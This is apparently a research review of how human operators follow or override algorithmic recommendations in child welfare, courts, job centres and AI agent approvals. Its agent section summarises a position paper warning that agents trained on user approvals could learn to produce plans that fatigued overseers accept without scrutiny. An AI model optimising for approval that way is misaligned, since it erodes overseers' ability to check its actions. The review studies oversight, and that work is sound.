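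*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) gives the fullest account of this problem. It reports on two years of fieldwork at a child welfare agency in Wisconsin, a private non-profit that handles cases for the state. Saxena observed 80 team meetings and interviewed 20 members of staff. The state requires the agency to use an assessment called Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS). Caseworkers fill in its 104 items using information from foster parents, within 30 days of a child's arrival or move and every six months after that.

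The designers of the CANS assessment intended it to help the people around a child talk about her needs and plan her care. The state has attached an algorithm that uses the answers to recommend mental health services, choose among five levels of foster home, and set the rate the state pays carers. Caseworkers are certified to conduct the assessment, but nobody trained them to handle the conflicts that these added uses create.

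CANS covers a child's behaviour over the past 30 days. One consultant described a child who becomes so ill every year around the holidays that a foster parent has to leave work to provide care. Everyone involved knows the illness is coming, but the form has no place to record it, so staff edit the scores in advance.

The models do not include this kind of override. The consultant changes the answers until the system recommends what she already thinks the child needs, and then accepts the recommendation. The decision and the recommendation match in the agency's records, so anyone who measured disagreement from those records would count her as following the system.

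### When the obstacle is not ignorance

Caseworkers edited CANS scores to keep foster parents as well as to improve a particular child's care. Staff told Saxena and Guha that there were too few good foster homes and that the basic rate was too low to keep people fostering. If a placement broke down for lack of money, the child would have to move again, and repeated moves do lasting harm. Higher scores meant higher payments, so caseworkers raised the scores. Some foster parents also pressed for more, saying they had received $1,500 for the previous child. New caseworkers learned from experienced ones how to enter the answers without attracting attention.

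The payment rule works against good care. When a child settles down, her scores improve and the carers' rate drops at the next assessment. A supervisor complained that foster parents who got children to therapy and into activities were paid half as much as others who made no effort.

Staff also changed scores when placing children, where no money was involved. If the system recommended a residential centre for a child with severe needs and the centres had no openings, staff changed the scores to fit a group home or foster home that had a place but was poorly equipped for that child.

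These people understood the system well enough to get the answers they wanted from it, and explaining the formula to them in more detail would have made this easier. The state, however, lost information. Its data on the mental health of foster children came to reflect the supply of beds and the price of keeping carers, so anyone using that data to plan services would be misled.

The evidence is good on what staff complained about but less direct on how often they edited scores. Saxena and Guha chose to interview experienced people because most case managers leave within two years. Of the 20 people they interviewed, only two were case managers and eight were supervisors. Most accounts of score-editing therefore come from people who supervise or advise the staff who fill in the forms, and the meetings the researchers observed were about planning cases.

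### Not knowing which mistake is worse

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) had people act as operators and then asked them what they had needed. Twelve students and researchers in computer science and psychology, in four groups of three, checked an AI system's marking of exam answers. All had marked in their subject before. Faas and colleagues told them that university rules required a person to check the marks, and gave them 20 minutes to check 82 answers, less than 15 seconds per answer.

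Most participants began by marking every answer from scratch and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon saw that they could not finish this way and found it frustrating. One psychologist said that she had known she was supposed to oversee the AI, but that the layout of the answers had drawn her back into her old marking habits. Her group's interface design therefore left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers.

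After giving up on checking everything, participants had to decide what to look for, and they chose different things. In one group, a participant looked for answers that had wrongly received full marks. This seemed the most efficient approach, but he felt bad about taking points away from students. Another member tried to make sure that no student failed because of the AI. She reasoned that an overly generous mark hurt nobody, and she found the work more pleasant. In a real exam, he would have lowered marks and she would have raised them, yet both could have said that they were checking the system as instructed.

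Allegheny's screeners have the same difficulty when weighing missed dangers against needless investigations. In the workshop, though, the researchers partly created the difficulty, because they asked participants to explore different ways of doing the job and no student's grade was at stake. The workshop shows how people decide when nobody has told them which error is worse, but not how often employers fail to tell them.

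In Douglas County, the screen showed the score next to the percentage of children at each score who were later placed outside the home. This was below 5% for every score under 9, and 35% for a score of 20. The teams discussed only the score. One team treated an 8 as neither high nor low, apparently because it is near the middle of a 20-point scale, although it meant a less than 5% chance of placement. Wildeman notes that a team could have chosen an acceptable level of risk and compared each percentage with it, but none did.

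How much risk to accept before sending an investigator to a family's home is a policy question, and it is not obvious that caseworkers should have been the ones to decide it. The county's training had said only that the scores did not dictate any action. A caseworker who complained that she didn't know what a score of 12 meant was asking both what a percentage meant and what her employer wanted her to do about it.

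### Who has to justify a disagreement

Lee and colleagues sort the systems in their interviews by who decides and who has to answer for the decision afterwards.

| Position of the system | Who makes the decision | Who answers for it | What staff wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Assistant", in hospitals | The clinician | The clinician | Warnings about when the tool is unreliable, in a form that suits their experience |
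| "Arbiter", in banks | The system | The employee facing the customer | Reasons and next steps to pass on, and a way to record exceptional circumstances |
| "Manager", in scheduling, hiring and similar work | The system's output is the default | Anyone who departs from it | The rules for allocating work, the pattern over time, and people to discuss it with |

The hiring case most closely matches McLaughlin and Spiess's model, in which operators share the organisation's aims but face a penalty for rejecting a recommendation. A recruiting director said that his team usually went along with the system unless somebody had a very strong reason not to, and that anyone who disagreed had to explain himself to the others. He said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." Nothing in his account suggests that the company forbade him to disagree or that he didn't understand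 the recommendation.

Crew members at a chain described a cruder form of enforcement, in which somebody came in once a week to check whether they were following the automated schedule. One said they followed it for a while after each complaint and then went back to doing as they liked. They faced consequences for going against the schedule only when the inspector was around.

In Douglas County, staff freely disagreed with the score. One team worried that a supervisor might reverse its decision "because of the score", but this was unusual. Wildeman suggests that the county's established procedure, in which a team works towards consensus, may have discouraged staff from deferring to the tool. The order of events may also matter. The caseworkers had already agreed on a decision when they saw the score, so they needed a strong argument to change it, whereas the recruiting director saw the recommendation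 first and needed an argument to depart from it. No study here compares the two orders directly, and a child protection team in Colorado differs from a recruiting office in many other ways. An agency could test the idea cheaply by showing the score to half its teams before the discussion and to the other half afterwards.

The bank's system approved or refused each loan and the employees told the customer, so they were not operators in the full sense, but they still had to account for the result. One loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. He could say nothing except that he was sorry. These employees most wanted to be able to tell customers what they could change to get a different answer. Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for the general pattern in which a system takes over some or all of a decision while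 the employee remains answerable for it.

### Learning from the score instead of the outcome

Operators rarely see more than their own part of the pattern. A crew member at the chain wondered why the same colleague always got the bar. He suspected that the system assigned stations by speed or skill, but he could not check. An explanation of one day's schedule would not have helped him much, because his complaint was about many days. Previously he could have asked a manager, and he missed those conversations.

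Staff also try to work out for themselves how a system behaves. In Douglas County, they made a game of guessing the score before they opened it. One caseworker guessed 8, and kept that guess after hearing that the family's history was "not too bad". The tool ran once a day, so reports that arrived after five in the afternoon had no score, and the teams guessed at those too. According to Saxena and Guha's summary of the 2022 interviews by Kawakami and colleagues, Allegheny's screeners thought the tool unreliable because it behaved unexpectedly, and they also played a game together to learn more about it.

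These games give quick feedback on a caseworker's predictions of the score, so she learns to predict it if she plays often enough. But the games don't show what later happens to the families, which she would need to know to judge whether to give the score any weight.

Staff who see later results may still need help to interpret them. A clinical therapist at the Wisconsin agency explained that children's behaviour often gets worse when they begin therapy, because they are starting to confront what happened to them. On a CANS assessment, this looks as if the treatment has failed. The caseworkers who filled in the assessments did not know about this concern, although the therapist worked at the same agency. Saxena and Guha mentioned it to a supervisor, who added that serious trauma does not always show in a child's behaviour, so CANS might be measuring the wrong things altogether.

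### Different accounts of what a system is for

The therapist had no objection to people using CANS, a set of 104 questions, to structure their discussion of a child before making a decision. She objected to staff entering data into a computer, looking for improvement, and making a decision if there was none. A supervisor at the same agency said money was the key part of these decisions. The state, meanwhile, required staff to use CANS to match children with services and homes.

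The agency had also built its own tool, 7ei (short for "seven essential ingredients"), and accounts of this tool agreed much more closely. Staff score a case in seven areas, such as the child's relationships and the carer's capacity, and the tool tracks how the scores change instead of predicting an outcome. Programme directors introduced it because they worried that only some teams were following the agency's approach to trauma, and they used the trends to monitor progress. One supervisor valued it mainly for the conversations it led to with her staff. These purposes differ but do not conflict. If scores trend downward, a clinical supervisor steps in to help, and no one's pay depends on the scores.

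In Denmark, the agency had built its prediction to identify people at risk of long-term unemployment, but the caseworkers thought AI would be valuable if it helped them argue their case to others. They wanted support when asking management for extra resources and when assigning an unemployed person to a particular programme. A high risk score, for example, would have been useful as evidence in a budget request. An employer that ignored these uses might not anticipate which scores its staff would cite.

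Lee and colleagues heard a sharper disagreement. A supply chain analyst complained that people who ignored the system's output and did their own thing "breaks everything for everyone else". He was thinking about how the work of many people fitted together, which the crew members could not see from their own jobs. They experienced their schedule mostly in terms of who got stuck with which job. The researchers recruited people individually, through mailing lists and flyers, so the contrast is between kinds of job and not necessarily between a manager and his own staff.

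Two studies of government agencies add the views of people higher up. Rajiv's (2023) master's thesis, *Elucidating a 'black-box' transcends explaining the algorithm*, draws on interviews with 16 managers, data scientists and specialist staff at two Dutch national agencies. The three groups needed different kinds of explanation and had trouble understanding one another's professional outlook. Many of the systems that the data scientists had built never went into use. Disagreement about what a system was for may have stopped these projects before any operator received a recommendation.

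*How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services* (Smith, Gillespie and colleagues, 2026) describes a more successful case. Revenue NSW, which collects fines and taxes for an Australian state, had automated the collection of unpaid debts from people's bank accounts. The number of these transactions rose from 6,905 in 2010 to 1.6 million in 2018, and the agency received many complaints because the process ignored whether the debtor was in a desperate situation. In 2018 the agency introduced a model to identify people who resemble known vulnerable customers. It exempts these people's accounts from automatic collection, and a caseworker contacts them, assesses their situation and decides whether to offer an alternative to paying.

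The design of this job meets several information needs. The purpose can be stated in one sentence. The caseworker learns about the case by talking to the person, and if the model has flagged someone who can easily pay, the mistake leads only to an unnecessary conversation. She has less chance to correct the model when it fails to flag someone, because those people do not come to her through this route. Smith and colleagues chose the case because the state government held it up as an example to others, and many of their interviewees had built, led or overseen the system. Their account is therefore better evidence of what the agency intended than of how the work looks to a caseworker with a full list of calls.

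### What the people affected ask

Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, asked future operators and future decision subjects about the same systems. Their 24 participants in Austria had little or no experience with AI. Half considered an algorithm that predicts jobseekers' chances of finding work, which a private company had developed for the public employment service. The other half considered a wristband that detects falls among older people. Participants had 30 minutes to question a researcher before casting a mock vote on whether to adopt the system.

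Participants asked 388 questions. Nearly half (187) were about the system's specifications, such as its inputs, errors and limits, and 89 were about its use in practice. Halfway through, the researcher handed out a list of standard questions that earlier researchers had collected from AI developers and designers. Many of the technical questions came up only then, so these totals overstate the interest in technical detail. Participants needed less prompting to ask about purpose, and those who thought a system was risky tended to ask why anyone wanted to introduce it.

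Jobseekers and counsellors shared some concerns about the employment algorithm but approached them from different positions. One jobseeker asked whether he would see the results of his analysis and whether he could appeal. One counsellor asked how errors could be corrected within the process. Another asked whether she could still have a proper conversation with a client, since some people open up only at the third or fourth meeting. A third asked whether counsellors would now have to perform better, which is a question about the employer's intentions towards staff.

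Operators thus need much of what decision subjects need, and they also need to know what the organisation expects of them. These needs can be closely connected. For example, the bank employees could not tell a refused customer what to change because nobody had told the employees.

### Whether more information would have helped

None of these researchers gave information to some operators, withheld it from others and compared their decisions. An operator who says she would decide better if she understood the system may be right, but she may also have other reasons for her decisions that are harder to admit to an interviewer, such as fearing a supervisor or not having read the manual.

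Some of the researchers' observations suggest that supplying information is not enough. The Douglas County teams had the placement percentages on the screen and did not use them. Schmude and colleagues spent half an hour with people in person, answering their questions. Nine participants became more confident in their decision, but only four thought they understood the system better, and six thought they understood it less well. A drop in self-rated understanding can be healthy if it means that someone has noticed how much she does not know. Rising confidence without better understanding is more worrying in an operator, because she could become more willing to override or follow the system without a better reason for doing so.

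The most encouraging evidence comes from a Wisconsin agency that invented its own tool, 7ei. Staff said that the tool helped them, and Saxena and Guha credit it with better decisions, though they had no comparison group and the agency was describing its own tool. The agency paid for continuing training in trauma, clinical supervision, and regular meetings at which experienced colleagues helped with difficult cases, rather than relying on an explanation of the tool. It taught the detailed scoring rules to only one member of each team, so that the others could concentrate on talking about the child.

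## Records of decisions made with deployed systems

Agency files cover far more decisions than any researcher could observe, and they do not depend on what staff will admit to an interviewer. The override rate, the share of recommendations that operators rejected, is the easiest figure to extract from these files, but on its own it is nearly useless for measuring how well operators decide.

Suppose a system issues 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. One group of operators overrides 50 recommendations and corrects 40 of the errors. It misses ten errors and changes ten right answers to wrong ones, so 20 decisions are wrong. A second group overrides 50 recommendations at random. On average it corrects two or three errors and changes 47 or 48 right answers to wrong ones, which leaves about 95 wrong decisions. Both groups have an override rate of 5%, but the first made fewer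 wrong decisions than the 50 that would have resulted from no overrides, and the second made more. If operators make n overrides and c of them correct an error, the number of wrong decisions is 50 + n − 2c, so overriding helps only when more than half the overrides are right.

### The outcome of the other choice

Counting how many overrides were correct requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, but no one can tell from the files on jailed defendants who would have reoffended if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the outcome (the "label" in machine learning) exists only for defendants the judge released. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) treat it as one of the main obstacles to comparing judges with algorithms.

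Court records show whether released defendants reoffended but not whether jailed defendants would have, and an invented example shows how serious this gap is. A score gives each of 100 defendants a 50% chance of reoffending. A judge releases 40 of them, and 8 reoffend. She may have used facts that the score leaves out to pick the safest 40, in which case 42 of the 60 people she jailed would have reoffended. Or the score may have been much too high for everybody, in which case only 12 of the 60 would have, and she jailed the other 48 needlessly. The court's records would be the same in both cases.

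Some courts assign cases to judges at random, which lets researchers estimate how some jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Suppose a lenient judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 reoffend, while a stricter judge with a comparable 100 releases 70 and 11 reoffend. If the stricter judge jails everyone the lenient one would jail and ten more, those ten account for the difference of five reoffenders. About half the defendants whom only the stricter judge jails would therefore reoffend if released. Researchers can't make this estimate for defendants whom even the most lenient judge jails, so they have to rely on assumptions.

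Even complete data on outcomes would not show whether an override was a mistake. A sentencing judge may also consider what punishment the crime deserves, and reoffending rates do not measure that. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem. It is less severe for bail in places where the law allows judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest.

### The scoring fault in Allegheny County

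A software fault in Allegheny County's risk score tool produced wrong recommendations that researchers could later identify. The fault, discovered some time after the county introduced the tool, caused database queries to return zeros at the time of scoring for some items that were not zero, so a family with a long history could appear to have a shorter one. Other inputs legitimately differed from later records because staff may change details as a case develops, such as whom they list as the alleged perpetrator.

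De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores that staff should have seen and compared them with the scores on the screen. Most of the scores matched or were very close. The researchers examined decisions from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding reports that had no score, that the law required the county to investigate, or that concerned families already under investigation. That left 11,802 reports on which the screeners had a choice.

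Introducing the tool changed which families the county investigated. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%, but the rate among reports whose corrected score would have qualified for the "mandatory" label rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards.

Staff also distinguished between right and wrong scores to some extent. They investigated 66% of all reports that the screen labelled "mandatory", but only 57% of those that carried the label by mistake. They did better with scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. With scores that were too high, De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear difference only in the top band. Supervisors had to approve many dismissals in that band, so a second person may have caught some of the errors.

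Staff investigated reports that deserved the "mandatory" label at about the same rate whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. This is hard to reconcile with the rise from 58% to 71%. If high displayed scores had caused the rise, it should not have occurred among reports with wrongly low scores. The groups with large errors may be too small to show the difference, or the new tool may have made staff read family histories more carefully in general.

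The corrected score is also a prediction, so a decision that agrees with it may still be wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore checked what happened after the investigations. Among investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county later offered services in more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest. This supports the screeners' judgement about the families they chose to investigate, but nobody knows how many of the families they dismissed needed help.

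Besides the score, the screeners had the call and the county's records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs were wrong. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who have always worked with a score, would do as well.

If the tool had displayed its inputs, somebody might have noticed the zeros, but staff might equally have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records. The fault shows why it is useful for staff to have information about a case from outside the system.

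### Better decisions without closer agreement

Allegheny's fault was accidental and did not affect families at random. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised experiment at another child protection agency, in a large Colorado county. From November 2020 to March 2022, the county's teams could see risk scores only for randomly selected families. A family that was reported again kept its original assignment. The trial covered 4,681 children, and about 170 workers took part.

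The score predicted removal from the home on the same 1-to-20 scale as the tools in Allegheny and Douglas counties. Team members heard the whole allegation, looked at the score and then discussed the case until they agreed. They could ignore the tool, but their notes show that they consulted it in at least 73% of cases when it was available.

Grimon and Mills measured outcomes using statewide hospital records, which cover children whether or not the county investigated their families. Random assignment also made the two groups comparable, so the selective labels problem does not undermine the main comparison. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower when teams had access to the score (p = 0.046). Injury admissions were 21% lower, though this result was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.068).

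The estimates have changed between drafts. In an earlier version, Grimon and Mills reported a 29% reduction in injuries. They have also dropped a highly significant result on disparities between groups of children after finding an error in their use of the statistical software. All six components fell, so the direction of the health effect seems fairly secure, but its size does not.

Teams with the score chose different children to investigate, but they did not investigate more families overall or more high-scoring families. Anyone who judged the tool by how closely decisions followed it would therefore have concluded that it had no effect. Children dismissed by teams with the score had less hospital-recorded harm afterwards than those dismissed by teams without it. When investigators visited families, they found existing injuries on about 11% of children if the team had the score, compared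 with 6% if it did not.

In the discussion notes, teams with the score were somewhat more likely to mention siblings and custody, and to use words such as "new" and "prior" that relate the allegation to the family's past. The benefit was almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where the notes contained question marks or the word "unclear". Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped by saving teams the effort of piecing together a family's history, which left them more attention for what had changed. They cannot rule out that seeing any number would have reminded people to think about the history.

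Requiring investigations at the top of the scale, which Allegheny's defaults encourage, might have brought the county little further benefit. Among dismissed children with a score of 20, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams did not have the score and only 0.1 above when they did. Staff with the score had thus already achieved much of what a compulsory rule might have, without the extra investigations. Many high-scoring families already had open cases or had recently been investigated, so another visit might have added little.

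In Northampton County, by contrast, supervisors placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care when they saw a score. Baron and colleagues' trial there, which covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months, found that showing supervisors the score also increased the services those children received and reduced later reports of maltreatment. Both trials found better outcomes, although operators moved towards the score in only one, but the two trials measured outcomes differently. Grimon and Mills regard repeat reports as a noisy measure of children's welfare, because they depend on who happens to be in a position to report a family. In their trial, repeat reports did not fall significantly.

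Conditions in the Colorado county were unusually good. Staff knew what kinds of records went into the score and what it predicted. In training, they had worked through examples in which they should not act on it, and nobody faced professional consequences for ignoring it. Because the same staff handled both groups of families, the trial shows the effect of the score given this preparation, but not how much the preparation contributed.

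### Judges who do not follow the recommendation

Virginia introduced risk assessment in sentencing to free prison space, because it expected violent offenders to serve longer terms. According to *Assessing Risk*, an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, the goal was to divert from prison the lowest-risk 25% of the drug and property offenders who would otherwise have gone there. *Judging Risk*, a *California Law Review* study of Virginia's judges, found that 46% of the offenders assessed in 2016 scored low enough to be eligible for an alternative sentence.

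Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied how risk scores affected sentences. Part of their evidence comes from offenders whose scores fell just above or below a cut-off, who should be alike in most respects except the recommendation. They found that judges responded to the scores but also departed systematically from the recommendations. They detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in the rate of imprisonment. According to a passage from the study quoted in The Washington Informer, judges instead shifted prison time from people with lower scores to people with higher ones.

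*Roadblock to Reform*, an earlier policy brief by the same two economists for the American Constitution Society, reports that the median Virginia judge diverted about 40% of the offenders whom the instrument recommended for diversion. After the state adopted the instrument, the share of all eligible offenders whom judges diverted fell from 34% to 33%, although full compliance could have raised it by up to a quarter. Since 40% is not far above 33%, the typical judge cannot have given much weight to a recommendation to divert.

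Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges were more lenient than recommended with some defendants, depending on their age, marital status and employment. The clearest case is young defendants, whose sentences became longer relative to other people's after the reform, but by much less than if judges had fully complied. Judges were also harsher than recommended with Black defendants. The published abstract calls the deviations "suggestive of alternative objectives".

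Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. They estimated shorter sentences and less imprisonment, with slightly more reoffending. They assumed that people the judges had jailed would, if released, have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had been jailing the more dangerous people at each score, reoffending would have increased by more than the estimate. Because of this selective labels problem, the simulation does not establish how much public safety the judges' discretion preserved.

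Judges in Kentucky overruled a bail recommendation even more often. The state made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk, but the median judge overruled this default about two-thirds of the time. The overall release rate for these defendants rose only from 63% to 67%.

Alex Albright's 2019 study of Kentucky, as De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise it, found that the racial gap in pretrial detention widened after the change, for two reasons. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, so the defendants who benefited were disproportionately white. Judges also overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often when the defendant was Black. A judge could notice the second problem by reviewing her own decisions, but would need statewide figures to see the first.

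A recommendation to release might protect a judge from blame as well as inform her, because she can point to the official score if the defendant reoffends. One could look for this effect by comparing defendants just on either side of the cut-off, whose risk is almost the same. A jump in releases there could hardly come from better information about risk, though it might reflect simple deference as well as protection from blame. Any such protection was evidently too weak to persuade the typical Kentucky judge. The brief discusses the politicised selection of state judges, and a judge who faces an election has reason to fear that even one defendant she releases will reoffend.

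Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied how well 62 judges overrode an algorithm's recommendations, using random case assignment to deal with the missing outcomes. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, some of these judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations. To find out why, Angelova and her colleagues collected details from the case reports that the algorithm did not use. The more successful judges were less likely to release people with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The less successful judges also used information that the algorithm lacked, but they tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict misconduct before trial.

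Green (2022) surveys the research in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* and concludes that people typically override algorithms in harmful ways, though he mentions the Allegheny study as a contrary finding. He cites several places where judges rejected recommendations to release defendants and so kept more people in jail. Whether this is harmful depends partly on how one weighs detention against crime. The evidence that judges were harsher with Black defendants at the same risk score is clearer evidence of harm, because no agency states that as an aim.

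The first randomised trial of a risk score in court found that the score made no measurable difference. The trial covered 1,891 cases but, as Grimon and Mills note, only one judge. When the judge had the score, decisions matched its recommendation 70% of the time, but both kinds of error were about as common as without it. Following the recommendations more often would have made these decisions worse, since a later analysis found that the algorithm alone would have made more mistakes than the judge alone, mostly by requiring cash bail unnecessarily.

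Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing, and they see no sign that judges rely on them too much. In Virginia, the influence of the recommendations declined over time, whereas one would expect it to grow if judges were gradually handing over their judgement. Much of the evidence is weak. In a meta-analysis they cite, more than half of the 22 studies had a serious risk of bias.

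Frequent overrides make it unlikely that people defer to a system in every case, but they don't rule out automation bias in particular cases. A judge who rejects 60% of the recommendations may still accept some of the others without checking them. Detecting this would require looking at how she handles recommendations known to be wrong, as De-Arteaga and colleagues could in Allegheny.

### Polish job centres

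Overrides were far rarer in Poland, where the labour ministry introduced a scoring system for unemployed people in May 2014. The system assigned each person to one of three profiles, which determined the programmes a job centre could offer them, according to Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance*. According to an article from HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, 2% of people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in profile III, where they had less chance of receiving help.

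Counsellors reportedly changed fewer than 1 in 100 of these classifications. Overrides are unlikely to have been rare because staff believed the profiles were nearly always right, although the figure alone looks like an extreme case of automation bias. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites an official evaluation in which 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% said the system should change. These answers came from job centres, and individual counsellors may have thought differently.

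The rules are a more plausible cause. According to HIIG's article, they made it difficult to change a person's category. A counsellor who thought a profile was wrong would have had to get past those rules, whereas a Virginia judge could simply pass a different sentence. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, gathered statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewed officials and unemployed people. It recommended that unemployed people should be able to appeal.

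Counsellors may also have used their discretion before the system produced a profile. They interviewed each unemployed person and matched the replies to preset answers, of which there were 22 for the main obstacle to finding work. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how open questions could lead to long replies, which the counsellor then had to fit into the preset answers. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and the possible answers from the unemployed, to prevent abuse. A counsellor who wanted a particular profile could presumably have chosen the answers that led to it, much as caseworkers in Wisconsin edited their assessments. It is unclear whether Polish counsellors did this, but an override rate would not count it if they did.

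### Approvals of AI agents' actions

Software companies now have similar records on a much larger scale. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files or running code. It may ask the user's permission before some steps, and developers can count how often users agree. The user often both sets the goal and checks the work as the operator, so there may be no separate organisation whose intent she could misunderstand.

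A user can have a high approval rate whether she checks actions carefully or not at all. If 20 of an agent's 1,000 proposed actions are harmful and she rejects 50, she may have stopped all 20 or none of them. Nobody learns whether a rejected action would have done damage, which is the selective labels problem again. Users who tire of the approval requests and switch them off are not counted in the approval rate, although they check least.

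In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that constant requests for approval produce "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users often have too much information, because an agent produces plans, intermediate results and explanations faster than anyone can read them. They may be unable to find out why the agent took a particular step. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that developers may treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version, which could make the system better at producing plans that tired people accept.

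Their paper argues a position and does not measure how often this happens, but it proposes some useful measurements. A company could check whether users spend longer on complicated requests than on simple ones. It could also plant known errors among an agent's proposals and count how many users catch. The planted errors would provide cases in which the right answer is known, which ordinary approval records lack. However, an employer could use the same data to judge staff for other purposes, and people who know about the planted errors may learn to look only for those.

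### Which causes fit which patterns

The rates at which operators followed recommendations vary enormously between these settings.

| Recommendation | How often operators followed it | Freedom to disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny: investigate, labelled "mandatory" | 66% | Supervisor's approval needed to dismiss |
| Virginia: divert from prison | About 40% (median judge) | Judge decides |
| Kentucky: release without money bail | 37% (median judge) | Default that the judge can overrule |
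| First court trial: bail recommendation | 70% | Judge decides |
| Poland: category of unemployed person | Reportedly over 99% | Rules made changes difficult |

Ranking these settings by how well their operators were informed would be a mistake, because the recommendations differ in accuracy and stakes. The most compliant staff also worked with a system that many job centres considered useless.

Missing information is the explanation that best fits the Colorado results. Staff kept the same duties and freedom but gained a summary of the family's history, and the improvement came in the cases they had found unclear. However, most of the facts in the summary were already available to them. They had lacked the time or attention to put those facts together, so even here information and workload are hard to separate.

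The judges who jailed people with out-of-state addresses may have lacked a different kind of information. A judge who always jails such defendants never sees them return to court on time, so she cannot correct her judgement from her own experience. The selective labels problem therefore affects operators as well as researchers. A court could tell her how often these defendants returned when other judges released them. If she then released more of them, she had probably been jailing them because she lacked this information.

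Judges sometimes assess risk wrongly even when they have the relevant facts. Research by Kleinberg and colleagues, reviewed by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that judges were most likely to release high-risk defendants when the current charge was minor, and that they treated low-risk defendants as dangerous when the current charge was serious. The judges could see the criminal records but gave too much weight to the current charge. Helping them weigh the facts they had would be more useful than giving them more facts.

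An operating constraint most likely explains why so few profiles were changed in Poland. If so, simpler rules for changing a profile should have led to many more changes without any new training. In Allegheny, the need for a supervisor's approval may have contributed to the rise in investigations of high-risk families, but the county introduced the rule and the score at the same time, so their effects cannot be separated using the records. Either fear of blame or a sincere belief that the default was too lenient could explain the reluctance to release people in Kentucky.

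A difference in values best explains why Virginia's judges were lenient towards young defendants. Youth raises the statistical risk of reoffending, but many people also think it makes an offender less blameworthy. A judge who holds both views understands the score but still has a reason to give a shorter sentence. Leniency towards people with jobs is harder to classify, because a judge may think that a job makes reoffending less likely or that prison would harm an employed person more.

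None of these causes neatly accounts for judges treating Black defendants more harshly when the recommendation is the same. This may reflect a prejudice that a judge would deny and has had no chance to notice, because she sees defendants one at a time. Figures on her past decisions would show her the pattern. Seeing it might not change how she decides, but her response would help show whether she had been unaware of the difference or content with it.

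## Experiments on information, instructions and incentives

Unlike agency records and interviews, experiments can settle whether an operator who had known more would have decided differently. Governments have rarely waited for such tests before requiring human oversight. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and found that policymakers seldom cite evidence that oversight achieves its aims.

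Most experiments on AI advice test whether a person and a system together do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people without it, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the system alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the system, but adding a person tended to make results worse when the system was better.

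The systems in those experiments are now old, and later work suggests that the average loss is avoidable. In McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring game, participants using a redesigned algorithm did better than unaided participants or the most accurate algorithm alone. The improvement came from changing the recommendations, while the instructions stayed much the same. Organisations may also want things other than accuracy, and an experiment that scores every answer as right or wrong cannot show whether people carried out an employer's priorities.

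### Explanations of a prediction

Researchers have tested explanations of individual predictions far more than any other kind of information. The other kinds include explanations of the organisation's values, which Tschiatschek and colleagues also propose giving to operators. In Vaccaro's meta-analysis, adding explanations did not significantly change how well people and systems performed together.

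Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases and chest X-rays and asked why each patient's breathing had failed. Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if an image also showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with the image. The images could have helped clinicians notice that the biased model relied on the wrong parts of the X-ray and ignore its predictions, but they prevented little of the loss of accuracy, and the difference of about two points could easily be due to chance.

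In *'Just Like I Thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers. They varied whether a recommendation agreed with the officers' professional intuition and whether it came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that agreed with their intuition, and explanations had no effect on their trust. The child protection teams in Douglas County behaved similarly when they looked for faults only in scores they disliked.

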